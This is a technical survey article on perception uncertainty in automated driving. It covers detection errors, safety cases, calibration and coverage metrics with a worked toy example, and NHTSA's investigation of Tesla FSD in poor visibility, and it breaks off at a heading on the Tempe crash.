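# Perception uncertainty in automated driving: what safety assurance requires and how post hoc methods fit deployed vehicles

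## How an automated vehicle perceives, and what a safety case is

Perception uncertainty in automated driving is an estimate, given as a number or a range, of how far the true scene around a vehicle may differ from what its perception system reports. Cameras, radar and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance by timing laser pulses) supply raw data, and neural networks turn the data into a list of objects. The vehicle steers and brakes based on this list, which is its only view of the road. The networks are sometimes wrong, so to show that the vehicle is safe, a manufacturer has to state how wrong they may be and how often.

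Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, treat perception as a form of measurement, which gives limited knowledge of the true value. In their example, a pedestrian is standing still in full view of a camera and a radar. The software has only sensor data, from which it computes hypotheses about what the pedestrian is doing, and these hypotheses may be wrong. Some detectors are built to estimate their own uncertainty. Post hoc methods add such an estimate to a trained detector without changing its weights.

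### One frame, from sensor to planner

*To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025), a survey of perception software, divides a typical driving system into sensing, perception, planning and control. Perception consists of detection, tracking and prediction.

As a car approaches a zebra crossing at 50 km/h, its LiDAR completes a sweep, commonly in about a tenth of a second, and produces one frame, a cloud of many thousands of points, each marking where a laser pulse met a surface. The points are not labelled as belonging to a person or a lamp post, so a neural network called the detector turns the frame into a list of labelled objects. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a LiDAR-based pipeline in which the detector works on a bird's-eye view of the cloud and identifies vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

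Each entry in the list is a detection, which consists of a box, a class and a score. A three-dimensional box usually takes seven numbers: three for the position of its centre, three for its length, width and height, and one for the direction it faces. A detector that works on a single camera image may give only a flat rectangle. The class is a word, such as "pedestrian", from a fixed list. The score is a number between 0 and 1, and the software usually discards detections whose score is below some threshold. For the person at the crossing, the entry might contain the class "pedestrian", a score of 0.83 and a box centred 24.1 m ahead and 2.3 m to the right.

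The score of 0.83 in that entry does not necessarily mean that 83 in 100 such detections are correct. It means that only if the detector is calibrated, so that its stated confidence agrees with the observed frequency of correct detections. In a standard detector, the score also applies to the detection as a whole, so the entry does not show whether the true distance could be 23 m or 26 m instead of the reported 24.1 m.

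The tracker then links detections from successive frames, so that the pedestrian in this frame and the pedestrian in the last one become a single object with a history. Many trackers use a Kalman filter. For each new frame, the filter predicts the position of every known object, the tracker matches new detections to these predictions, and the filter corrects each position to a weighted average of the two. An ordinary LiDAR frame contains only positions, so the tracker also uses this process to estimate speed. It can also combine detections from different sensors. *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes a tracker that combines separate detections from cameras, LiDARs and radars and corrects for the time that detection took. Such delays matter on ordinary roads too, because a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 m in a tenth of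 a second.

A prediction module then estimates where each tracked object will go, and the planner uses the result to choose a path and speed. By this point most of the original data is gone. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026) points out that interfaces between modules often pass on only selected quantities such as position, velocity and acceleration. Designers have not yet found a practical way to stop errors from accumulating along the chain. Some systems, such as the pipeline in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, also build an occupancy grid, a map of free and blocked space, directly from the LiDAR returns, so an object that the detector missed may still register as an obstacle.

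A growing number of developers are replacing the modules with end-to-end systems, which map raw sensor data directly to a planned path. Stratil and colleagues name Wayve and NVIDIA among the companies that use them. Such a system need not produce a list of objects. Without one, there are no detections to attach an uncertainty to, and validation is harder. In October 2026, according to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposed that the UN working group on automated driving examine whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements.

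### How a detection can be wrong

Developers find a detector's errors by comparing its output with boxes that human labellers have drawn around the real objects. *WorkIng* (2026), a dataset of highway work zones, uses a scheme that covers the main cases:

- a missed object: a labelled object that matches no detection;
- an object that is not there: a detection with nothing suitable nearby;
- a wrong class: a box in the right place with the wrong name;
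- a misplaced box: a detection that matches no object, although one of the same class lies within 4 m.

Under the scheme, a detection is correct if its class is right and its centre lies less than 2 m from the labelled centre. That may be adequate for comparing detectors, but a box 1.5 m out of place is a serious error for a car about to pass a cyclist, and it still counts as correct.

All of these errors occur in ordinary traffic. In one dense highway scene in *FOMO-3D* (2026), a paper on detecting rare kinds of object, a LiDAR-only detector mistook a vehicle for a cyclist and detected a traffic cone that wasn't there. All three detectors in the comparison missed two real cones. In another scene, the paper's own detector mistook a truck for a trailer. Glass causes another kind of error, because laser pulses bounce off it and return as if from an object behind it. In the test data of *Ghost-FWL*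 (2026), a standard detector mistook 67.9% of these ghost reflections for pedestrians. After a filter removed most of the ghost points, the share fell to 1.34%.

The harm a perception error can do depends on where it occurs. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) separates boxes that are the wrong size or slightly out of place from boxes drawn where there is no pedestrian, because an extra box in a real crowd disturbs driving less than a falsely detected pedestrian in an empty lane. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, note that missing or falsely detecting a vehicle close to the car may be hazardous, while the same error far away may be harmless. Their main example is a car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. If the detector misses an oncoming vehicle, or misplaces it enough that the tracker misjudges its speed,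 the car may pull out in front of it.

One bad frame will seldom cause that, because the tracker carries a known object forward through a short gap. Errors that repeat across frames are more likely to, and whether they repeat depends on their source. Salay and colleagues contrast rain with an oncoming car whose surface reflects laser light badly. Rain disturbs each frame more or less independently, so the errors can average out. The car's surface produces the same error in every frame, which leaves the tracker with no better data to correct it.

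### Driver assistance, automated driving and the operational design domain

An error also matters less if a person can catch it. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), governs driver assistance systems that steer, accelerate and brake while a human supervises. The driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible. The regulation allows for such a system failing to recognise some conditions, because the driver is expected to be in control at all times.

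Automated driving removes that safeguard. An automated driving system, defined as levels 3 to 5 on the scale of the engineering body SAE, has to manage every reasonably expected situation within its operational design domain (ODD) without input from the driver. The ODD is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. For example, it might cover only snow-free motorways in daylight at speeds below 100 km/h. Errors that an attentive driver would have corrected, such as failing to detect a cone, now have to be rare enough, or harmless enough, for the vehicle to cope with alone.

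The ODD also limits what the manufacturer has to show. The manufacturer of a daytime motorway system does not need to prove that it can detect pedestrians on a dark village street, provided that the vehicle does not drive itself there. Within the ODD, however, the manufacturer is responsible for the system's safety in all permitted conditions, including uncommon ones.

### Training, freezing and distribution shift

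Developers train a detector on a large number of recorded frames in which labellers have marked the objects. A training program runs the frames through the network, compares the output with the labels, and adjusts the network's weights (the millions of numbers that determine its output) in small steps to reduce the difference. Developers then validate the network on recordings that were not used in training. Once the results satisfy them, they fix the weights and install the same network in every vehicle. It is then a frozen detector, which means that driving does not change it and it does not learn from its mistakes on the road.

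Test results are valuable when the network is frozen, because the network on the road is then the one that was validated. But a network seldom stays frozen for the life of the vehicle. Salay and colleagues observe that developers may retrain perception networks frequently, as they find useful new examples or conditions change, and that every new version requires safety work. In the scheme they propose, most of the safety argument still applies to a new version, but developers have to recompute or recheck the error rates measured on the old one.

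Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers trained or tuned a network and the data it processes in use. A fleet trained in California that starts work in Hamburg in November will encounter different vehicles, lower sun and wetter roads. The car itself can also cause the shift. Czarnecki and Salay mention sensors that are misaligned, or calibrated differently from those that recorded the training data. Staying within the ODD protects only partly against distribution shift, because the ODD may include conditions, such as heavy rain, that are scarce in the training recordings.

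### Two sources of uncertainty

Suppose a lorry ahead throws up spray that partly hides a pedestrian. The droplets blur the camera image and scatter the laser pulses, so only a few points come back from the person. Those points might fit a pedestrian, a post or a denser patch of water. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from noise or missing information in the sensor data. More training examples of pedestrians in spray would help the network interpret the points it receives, but would not recover the missing ones. Czarnecki and Salay list distance, occlusion, poor light and sensor limits among the causes of aleatoric uncertainty.

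Now suppose that the air is clear and the road dry, and a three-wheeled street sweeper pulls out, a type of vehicle absent from the training data. The sensors return a dense, sharp picture of it, but training has not prepared the network to handle that shape. The network may report a car, a truck and a trailer in three successive frames, or nothing at all. This is epistemic uncertainty, which stems from what the network has not learned and which more or better training data could reduce.

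The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. The vehicle can slow down in spray, or the manufacturer can add a sensor that copes better with water. Developers can address the unfamiliar sweeper by collecting recordings of sweepers and retraining. The two problems often occur together in traffic, as when the sweeper is behind the spray, and it is impossible to tell from a single low score which one caused it. A high score is not reassuring either, because ordinary training does not ensure that unfamiliar objects receive low scores.

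### What a safety case is

In the car industry, safety means the absence of unreasonable risk, a definition that *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) takes from the industry's standards. People can disagree about which risks are unreasonable, so a manufacturer has to argue in writing that its vehicle's risks are reasonable. This document is called a safety case. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) defines it as an ordered argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use under stated operating conditions. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims beneath it and evidence at the bottom.

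Salay and colleagues cite a small example from work by Gauerhof and colleagues on pedestrian detection. Filled out a little, it runs as follows.

- Claim: the vehicle stops at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing.
- Argument: the vehicle will stop if the detector finds the pedestrian in time and places them within 50 cm of their true position, the planner responds to that position by braking, and the brakes work. Each of these conditions becomes a narrower claim.
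- Evidence for the detector's part: test results from recorded crossings where the pedestrian's true position is known, together with a record showing that the recordings span the light and weather of the ODD.

Some links in this tree are stronger than others. If the three conditions are sufficient, the main claim follows logically from them. The step from the test recordings to next year's traffic is a generalisation, which can fail even when every test was sound. Salay and colleagues therefore follow the computer scientist John Rushby in confining generalisation to the bottom of the tree, where a critic can find it. The usual diagram notation shows how the claims are connected but gives little help in judging whether the evidence is sufficient.

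No detector will meet the 50 cm claim every time, so a workable version must also state how often the detector may exceed 50 cm and in which conditions. Czarnecki and Salay therefore want safety requirements on perception to set bounds on uncertainty for different driving situations.

Four sets of documents shape what goes into such a case:

- ISO 26262, the functional-safety series that opens with ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), deals with faults, such as a camera that stops working.
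- ISO 21448, or ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with performance limits where nothing has broken, such as a working camera that misses a pedestrian in glare; the usual abbreviation is SOTIF.
- ISO/PAS 8800, or ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals with AI in road vehicles, trained networks included.
- The UN rules on automated driving, which a UN forum approved in June 2026 according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), consist of Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185.

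The UN rules bring the safety case into vehicle regulation. In January, the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, invited comments on a draft that already required a valid safety case for the driving system (*Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force, because governments have six months to object under a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July.

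## What perception uncertainty is and how its quality is measured

A safety requirement that bounds perception uncertainty must specify what the uncertainty is about. It must also include a test of the uncertainty estimates, because a detector can attach an estimate to every object even when those estimates are worthless.

### Existence, class and state

An object list may contain a pedestrian 24.1 m ahead with a score of 0.83. This entry can be wrong because nothing is there, because the object is a cyclist, or because the pedestrian is actually 26 m away. Engineers call the uncertainty about these possible errors existence, class and state uncertainty, respectively. The state covers position, size, heading and speed.

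Hess, Petersson and Svensson (2022), in *Object Detection as Probabilistic Set Prediction*, put all of this into one model. Each detection has a probability *r* that the object exists. If it does exist, there is a probability *p(c)* for each class *c* and a probability density *p(b)* over possible boxes *b*:

$$f(\text{nothing there}) = 1 - r, \qquad f(\text{class } c,\ \text{box } b) = r \cdot p(c) \cdot p(b)$$

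In many detectors the score is in effect the product of *r* and *p(c)*. A score of 0.83 can come from an *r* of 0.99 and a pedestrian probability of 0.84. Something is then almost certainly in the road, though it may be a cyclist, and the car should brake. The same score can come from an *r* of 0.84 and a pedestrian probability of 0.99, which leaves about a one-in-six chance that the road is empty. The score combines uncertainty about existence and class in one number, which is unreliable unless the detector is calibrated, and it contains no information about *p(b)*.

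Detectors that do estimate state uncertainty differ in how much of the state they include. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov et al., 2026) uses detectors that give a spread for position, size and heading but not for velocity, although a misjudged speed is one of the errors that can cause the left-turn crash. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (Zhang, Zeng et al., 2026) estimates the uncertainty of nine values, including velocity, but then adds the nine variances (squared standard deviations) into one number per box, which mixes square metres with squared angles and squared speeds. This sum can rank boxes by certainty, but a planner cannot use it to determine how many metres to leave around a pedestrian.

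### Seven factors that shape the uncertainty

Czarnecki and Salay trace perceptual uncertainty to seven factors, and propose a way to assess each:

- **The concept.** People may disagree about what counts as a pedestrian, for example someone pushing a bicycle. Experts can review the definition, and developers can count how often labellers disagree.
- **Coverage of the development data.** The recordings may lack situations that occur in the ODD. Extra labels for lighting, clothing and the like let developers count what they have, but only field testing turns up situations that nobody thought of.
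- **The situation.** Occlusion, clutter and the like leave room for several interpretations. Tests can show how much each one matters.
- **The sensors.** Range, resolution, noise, calibration and placement limit the information that arrives. Sensitivity studies can measure the effect on a given network.
- **The labels.** Labellers make slips and have to guess at unclear objects. Comparing several labellers gives an estimate of how often.
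- **The model.** Developers do not know exactly what the network has learned. Confidence measures can estimate this while the vehicle drives.
- **The operational domain.** This is the risk of distribution shift. One way to detect it is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input, which reproduces unfamiliar input badly. The rate of such input is then a measure of the mismatch.

The paper is a position paper and does not measure how much each factor contributes, but its list helps show what an uncertainty estimate computed in the vehicle can include. The network's estimate may reflect the situation and the model, but it cannot show that labellers disagreed about the concept or that developers left a kind of road user out of their tests. Evidence on those points has to come from development.

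Labels also limit every measure that follows, because a labeller drew the "true" box used in each test. Hess and colleagues point out that the spread of a perfect prediction would equal the noise in the labels. If labellers place a pedestrian's centre only to within 20 cm, no test against their boxes can confirm an uncertainty of 5 cm.

### Ten detections

The measures are easiest to compare on one small set of data. Suppose a test recording contains nine pedestrians and a detector reports ten. A detection is correct if its centre is less than 2 m from the labelled centre, the limit that Beemelmanns and colleagues take from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. For simplicity, the detector's boxes are wrong only in their distance from the car, and the detector gives a standard deviation for that distance. The data are invented.

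| No. | Score | Correct? | Error (m) | Stated standard deviation (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.92 | yes | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.90 | yes | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.87 | no, misplaced | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.86 | yes | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.65 | yes | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0.60 | no, nothing there | – | – |
| 8 | 0.55 | yes | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 0.35 | yes | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.25 | no, nothing there | – | – |

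Seven of the ten detections are correct. Detection 4 belongs to a real pedestrian, but its box is too far from the pedestrian's true position to count as correct. The ninth pedestrian, behind a parked van, has no box. Detections 7 and 10 match no real pedestrian and so have no true position, which leaves eight boxes with an error to compare with the stated standard deviation.

### Calibration of the score

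The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). For an ordinary classifier, it sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

For a detector, accuracy would have to include the objects it missed, and those have no score. Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, therefore replaced accuracy with precision, the share of detections that are correct. The result is the detection expected calibration error:

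$$\text{D-ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{score}_b - \text{precision}_b\bigr|$$

Here *n_b* is the number of detections in bin *b* and *n* is the total number of detections. If the toy set is divided into three bins at scores of 0.4 and 0.7, the top bin has an average score of 0.90 and a precision of 0.80, the middle bin has 0.60 and 0.67, and the bottom bin has 0.30 and 0.50. The D-ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.07 + 0.2 × 0.20, or 0.11.

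That figure depends on which detections the software keeps. If it discards those scoring below 0.5, the D-ECE appears to improve, falling to 0.09, even though the software has discarded detection 9, a real pedestrian. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) compared five detectors and found that one had the worst D-ECE at a threshold of 0.3 but the best at 0.7. A D-ECE is therefore meaningful only at the threshold the vehicle uses.

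D-ECE also treats number 8, which is 1.2 m out of place, as fully correct. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, introduced a localisation-aware version, LaECE. It compares the score with precision multiplied by the average overlap of the correct boxes. Overlap here means intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

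$$\text{LaECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{score}_b - \text{precision}_b \times \overline{\text{IoU}}_b\bigr|$$

The full measure computes this for each class and averages the results. In three dimensions, Beemelmanns and colleagues replace overlap with a quality value that falls from 1 when the predicted centre is exactly right to 0 when it is 2 m off. With that rule, the toy set has a LaECE of 0.18, so the confidence scores look worse calibrated when placement is included.

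Kuzucu and colleagues go further and drop the minimum overlap for a correct match, so that the score should equal the overlap itself. They argue that a car whose box has an overlap of 0.48 should not get a target score of zero, as if no car were there. The drawback is that a score of 0.8 no longer means that 80% of such detections are correct, which is what a safety engineer would want it to mean.

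### Coverage and sharpness of the box

For the state, the corresponding check is coverage, the share of stated ranges that contain the true value. If the stated uncertainty is a bell curve, a range meant to hold the true value with probability *p* extends *s(p)* standard deviations to each side. For 90%, *s(p)* is 1.645. With *e_i* for the error of box *i* and *σ_i* for its stated standard deviation, the observed coverage over *N* boxes is

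$$\hat{\pi}(p) = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : |e_i| \le s(p)\,\sigma_i\,\}$$

In the toy set, the 90% ranges contain the true distance for six of the eight boxes, or 75%. The 50% ranges contain it for three, or 38%. The stated uncertainties are too small at both levels. Beemelmanns and colleagues average the gap between observed coverage and *p* over all levels and call the result the miscalibration area, which is 0.15 here. They compute it only on correct detections, which in the toy set would leave out number 4 and raise the coverage of the 90% ranges to 86%. Anyone reporting coverage therefore needs to state which boxes it includes.

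A detector could reach any coverage by giving wide enough ranges, so it must also be sharp, meaning that its ranges are narrow. The 90% ranges in the toy set are 1.6 m wide on average. Stretching them all by 22% would cover number 5, raising coverage to seven out of eight and the average width to 2.0 m. To cover number 4 as well, the average width would have to grow to 6.0 m, and a car that avoided the whole range could hardly pass a pedestrian on the pavement.

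### Discrimination

Discrimination is the ability to tell wrong detections from correct ones. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct detection has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(\text{score}_{\text{correct}} > \text{score}_{\text{wrong}})$$

The AUROC is the fraction of pairs of a correct and a wrong detection in which the correct one has the higher score, with ties counted as half. The toy set has 7 × 3 = 21 such pairs, and the correct detection has the higher score in 15 of them, so the AUROC is 0.71. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged.

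### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule grades a stated probability against what happened, and lower values are better here. The rule is proper if, on average, no stated distribution gets a better grade than the true one. A proper rule measures calibration and sharpness together. A common choice for detection scores is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct detection and 0 for a wrong one. The toy set's Brier score is 0.20.

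For boxes, Harakeh and Waslander (2021), in *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors*, compare two proper rules. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) depends only on the probability density that the detector gave to the true value. For a single distance with a bell-shaped uncertainty, and leaving out a constant, it is

$$\text{NLL}_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{e_i^2}{\sigma_i^2} + \ln \sigma_i^2\right)$$

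The energy score uses the whole distribution. If *Z* and *Z′* are independent draws from the stated distribution and *z* is the true value, it is

$$\text{ES} = \mathbb{E}\,|Z - z| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|Z - Z'|$$

The average NLL of the eight toy boxes is 1.92, and box 4 accounts for all of it. Its NLL is 17.1 because its error is six times its stated standard deviation, while the NLLs of the other seven boxes add up to −1.7. The average energy score is 0.52 m, and box 4 accounts for about half of it.

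Harakeh and Waslander show how NLL and the energy score differ by giving every box from DETR, a widely used image detector, the same artificial spread and then varying it. NLL rose most steeply when the spread was too small, and the energy score when it was too large. A network can therefore get a tolerable NLL by giving every box a wide spread, whether or not the box is accurate, but the energy score penalizes this. The energy score distinguishes poorly between very narrow distributions. Harakeh and Waslander recommend using both kinds of scoring rule, separately for correct, misplaced and false detections. A false detection has no true box to compare with, so only the width of its predicted spread can be examined.

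### Accuracy and certainty

A planner may need only a yes or no: can it rely on this box? Zhang and colleagues use measures from work on image segmentation that suit this case. They call a box certain if its uncertainty is below a threshold and accurate if its error is below another, and count the combinations:

$$P(\text{accurate} \mid \text{certain}) = \frac{n_{\text{accurate, certain}}}{n_{\text{certain}}}, \qquad P(\text{uncertain} \mid \text{inaccurate}) = \frac{n_{\text{inaccurate, uncertain}}}{n_{\text{inaccurate}}}$$

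They set the uncertainty threshold at the average uncertainty of the validation data and, for errors in the box values, the error threshold at the average error. In the toy set these are 0.5 m and 0.65 m. Numbers 1 to 6 are certain, and all of these except number 4 are accurate, so P(accurate|certain) is 5/6, or 0.83. Of the two inaccurate ones, numbers 4 and 8, only number 8 is uncertain, so P(uncertain|inaccurate) is 0.5.

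The average error is a convenient threshold for comparing methods, but it has no connection with safety. If the average error is a metre, a box with an error of 90 cm counts as accurate. In a safety case, the threshold would come from the safety claim itself, such as the 50 cm limit at the crossing. In the toy set, that limit happens to give the same result as the average.

Either measure can be high even when the uncertainty labels are uninformative. Six of the eight boxes are accurate, so labeling boxes "certain" at random would give a P(accurate|certain) of about 0.75. Calling every box uncertain would raise P(uncertain|inaccurate) to 1, but the car would brake for everything. Zhang and colleagues also report the share of boxes that are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain. That share is 0.75 in the toy set, the same as a method would get by calling every box certain.

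The measures suit different safety questions:

| Safety question | Measure | Toy set |
|---|---|---|
| Is a pedestrian with a score of 0.9 real nine times out of ten? | Calibration (D-ECE) | 0.11 |
| Do the 90% ranges contain the true position 90% of the time? | Coverage | 75% |
| Are the ranges narrow enough to plan with? | Sharpness (average width) | 1.6 m |
| Do wrong detections have lower scores than correct ones? | AUROC | 0.71 |
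| Which detector gives the better uncertainties overall? | Brier score; NLL and energy score | 0.20; 1.92 and 0.52 m |
| How often is a box accurate when the planner relies on it? | P(accurate given certain) | 0.83 |
| How often does a badly placed box come with a warning? | P(uncertain given inaccurate) | 0.50 |
| How many pedestrians have no correct box? | Miss rate | 2 of 9 |

### Where single measures fail

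A detector that gives every box a score of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for deciding which pedestrian to brake for. Similarly, giving all ten toy detections a score of 0.7 reduces the D-ECE to zero but also lowers the AUROC to 0.5. The Brier score rises only from 0.20 to 0.21, so even a proper scoring rule can change very little on a set like this when the scores lose all discrimination.

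The opposite failure is a perfect ranking with poor calibration. Suppose the seven correct detections all had a score of 0.99 and the three wrong ones 0.98. The AUROC would be 1, while the D-ECE would be 0.29. A planner that treated 0.98 as the probability that a detection was correct would brake for three pedestrians who were either absent or not where the detector had located them. A threshold between the two scores would prevent this, but developers would have to find it on test data, and it would have to keep separating correct from wrong detections on the road.

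Uncertainty about unfamiliar objects is harder to assess, because all these measures depend on what is in the test data. If the test contains no street sweepers, a detector can do well on every line of the table and still report a sweeper as a car with a score of 0.95. Harakeh and Waslander tested for this with images that contained none of the 80 kinds of object in the training data. Their detectors, which they had trained to estimate box uncertainty, gave wider spreads to false detections on these images than on familiar ones. This result is encouraging, but it compares whole sets of images, and a detector can still give a single sweeper a narrow spread. Oksuz and colleagues also consider the usual ways of testing detectors on unfamiliar data improper.

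### The pedestrian without a box

If a detector misses a pedestrian behind a van, it outputs no box for that pedestrian, so there is no confidence score to calibrate and no uncertainty range to check. D-ECE, LaECE, coverage, AUROC and the accuracy–certainty measures would all stay the same if the detector missed fifty such pedestrians instead of one.

Conde, Lopes and Premebida (2023), in *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection*, call calibration that covers only reported boxes "local". For "global" calibration, they treat a missed object as a detection with a score of 0. Their quadratic score adds up squared errors as the Brier score does, plus 1 for every miss:

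$$\text{QGC} = \sum_{\text{correct}} (1 - \text{score})^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}} \text{score}^2 + n_{\text{missed}}$$

In the toy set, the ten detections add up to 1.97. The two pedestrians without a correct box add 2, slightly more than all the detections together. A second measure treats each miss as a wrong detection with a score of 1 and adds it to the top bin of the D-ECE.

Conde and colleagues tested the measures by adding more and more misses to an image detector's results. Their global measures got steadily worse, while D-ECE did not change. When they added noise and blur to the images, D-ECE even improved at the stronger levels. A method that only rescales the scores of existing boxes, and so cannot recover a missing one, improved D-ECE but none of the global measures.

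It is debatable whether the quadratic score still measures calibration. A detector that misses many objects gets a bad result however well its confidence scores match reality, so the measure partly repeats what the miss rate already shows. The quadratic score also summarizes performance on a test, so it doesn't provide a value the car can use as it approaches the van.

Hess and colleagues offer something closer to a number for the car. Their model adds an intensity *λ*, which gives the expected number of undetected objects of each kind at each place. An expected number of 0.05 behind the van would mean one undetected pedestrian in twenty such scenes. Their NLL for the whole scene then includes a term for missed objects:

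$$\int \lambda(y)\,dy \;-\; \sum_{\text{missed } j} \ln \lambda(y_j)$$

The first part penalises a detector that predicts undetected objects everywhere, and the second penalises one that gives a low intensity where there was an object. However, *λ* is built from detections with a score below 0.1. It is therefore close to zero where the network has produced not even a weak detection, which is likely for a fully hidden pedestrian.

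### What an average can hide

Suppose a test contains 900 car detections and 100 pedestrian detections, all with a score of 0.90. If 92% of the car detections and 72% of the pedestrian detections are correct, the overall precision is 90% and the D-ECE is zero, even though 28% of the pedestrian detections are wrong. Computing the error separately for each class and averaging the two gives 0.10. *Query2Uncertainty* reports its measures this way because a few frequent classes dominate its data, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives the same reason why LaECE averages over classes.

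Averaging coverage by class can still hide poor coverage within a class. If one pedestrian in ten is more than 40 m away, and the ranges contain the true position for 94% of the nearer pedestrians but only 54% of the farther ones, coverage for pedestrians is 90% overall. That may be acceptable for a car in town, which has time to measure the position again, but distant vehicles are critical for a car turning left across fast oncoming traffic. The hazards in the safety case should therefore determine which groups are checked separately.

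Calibration error may also depend on position in the image. Küppers and colleagues found that one detector's calibration error grew towards the edges of the image, where a pedestrian stepping off the kerb first appears. The overall error hardly reflected this. A later thesis, *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023), found only a minor connection between position and miscalibration, so developers should test their own detector before assuming the effect is present or absent.

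Splitting the data can leave too few detections in each bin to measure calibration reliably. With the 25 bins that Beemelmanns and colleagues use, a rare class with 50 detections has two per bin on average. The precision of a bin with two detections can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so even a perfectly calibrated detector would have a large measured calibration error.

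## Why a vehicle should know how uncertain its perception is

An uncertainty estimate takes effort to develop and computing time to run, and a manufacturer could spend both on making the detector more accurate instead. The argument for having the estimate in the vehicle rests on four premises:

1. Developers cannot eliminate perception errors.
2. The vehicle can recognise some errors, or the conditions that cause them, while it is driving.
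3. It has safer responses than carrying on as before: it can slow down, keep more distance, alert a driver or stop.
4. To choose among these responses, it needs a number.

### Errors that remain

Spray in front of a pedestrian destroys information that training cannot restore, and no collection of recordings contains every vehicle a car may meet. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) includes simulated drives in heavy rain, or in rain at night, with a parked ambulance blocking part of the view. In one drive, the perception system's confidence rose and then fell, and detection came too late to leave the car a safe margin.

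Road tests give a rough idea of how much perception contributes to failures. *SOTIF Entropy* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of 3,695 takeovers from road tests in California in 2020, which attributes about 90% of them to performance limits in the software. Perception accounted for 14% of that group and planning for 35%. A manufacturer could reasonably work on planning first, but perception still accounted for over 450 takeovers, and a planner also makes bad decisions when its object list is wrong.

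The premise holds even if detectors keep improving, as long as the remaining errors are frequent or harmful enough to matter in a vehicle that nobody supervises.

### Late warnings: the Tesla investigation

Whether a vehicle can recognise its own perception failures is a harder question, and a US investigation of Tesla is directly relevant to it. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver assistance system that relies on cameras alone and that a human has to supervise. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection system" meant to detect when glare, fog, dust or similar conditions impair the cameras and to warn the driver in time.

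NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) of Tesla's FSD in poor visibility in October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed that evaluation on 18 March 2026, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes of this kind, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

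On the same day, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. A second NHTSA summary adds six recent incidents that may be related. It also extends the agency's concern to a newer version of the degradation detection system, which Tesla began developing in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's analysis, this update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, so there may have been more than nine crashes.

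In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognise each kind of obscurity, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognise at all. NHTSA also asked about Tesla's 2024 decision to change the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove its chime. Answers were due by 12 August. As of early December, the agency had neither announced a recall nor closed the case, so the defect remains an allegation.

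In April 2025 Tesla announced "direct photon-counting", a way of reading the cameras that it said eliminates the degradation from glare. NHTSA has asked for the test results. Even if they support this claim, fog and dust scatter light before it reaches the lens, and a better way of reading the camera cannot recover that lost light.

The nine crashes only partly support the premise about recognition. According to Tesla, a better monitor might have made a difference in three of them. The crashes also show why monitoring the whole camera image is useful alongside uncertainties for single objects, because FSD assigns no score or range to a vehicle it never detects.

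### Changing classifications: the Tempe crash

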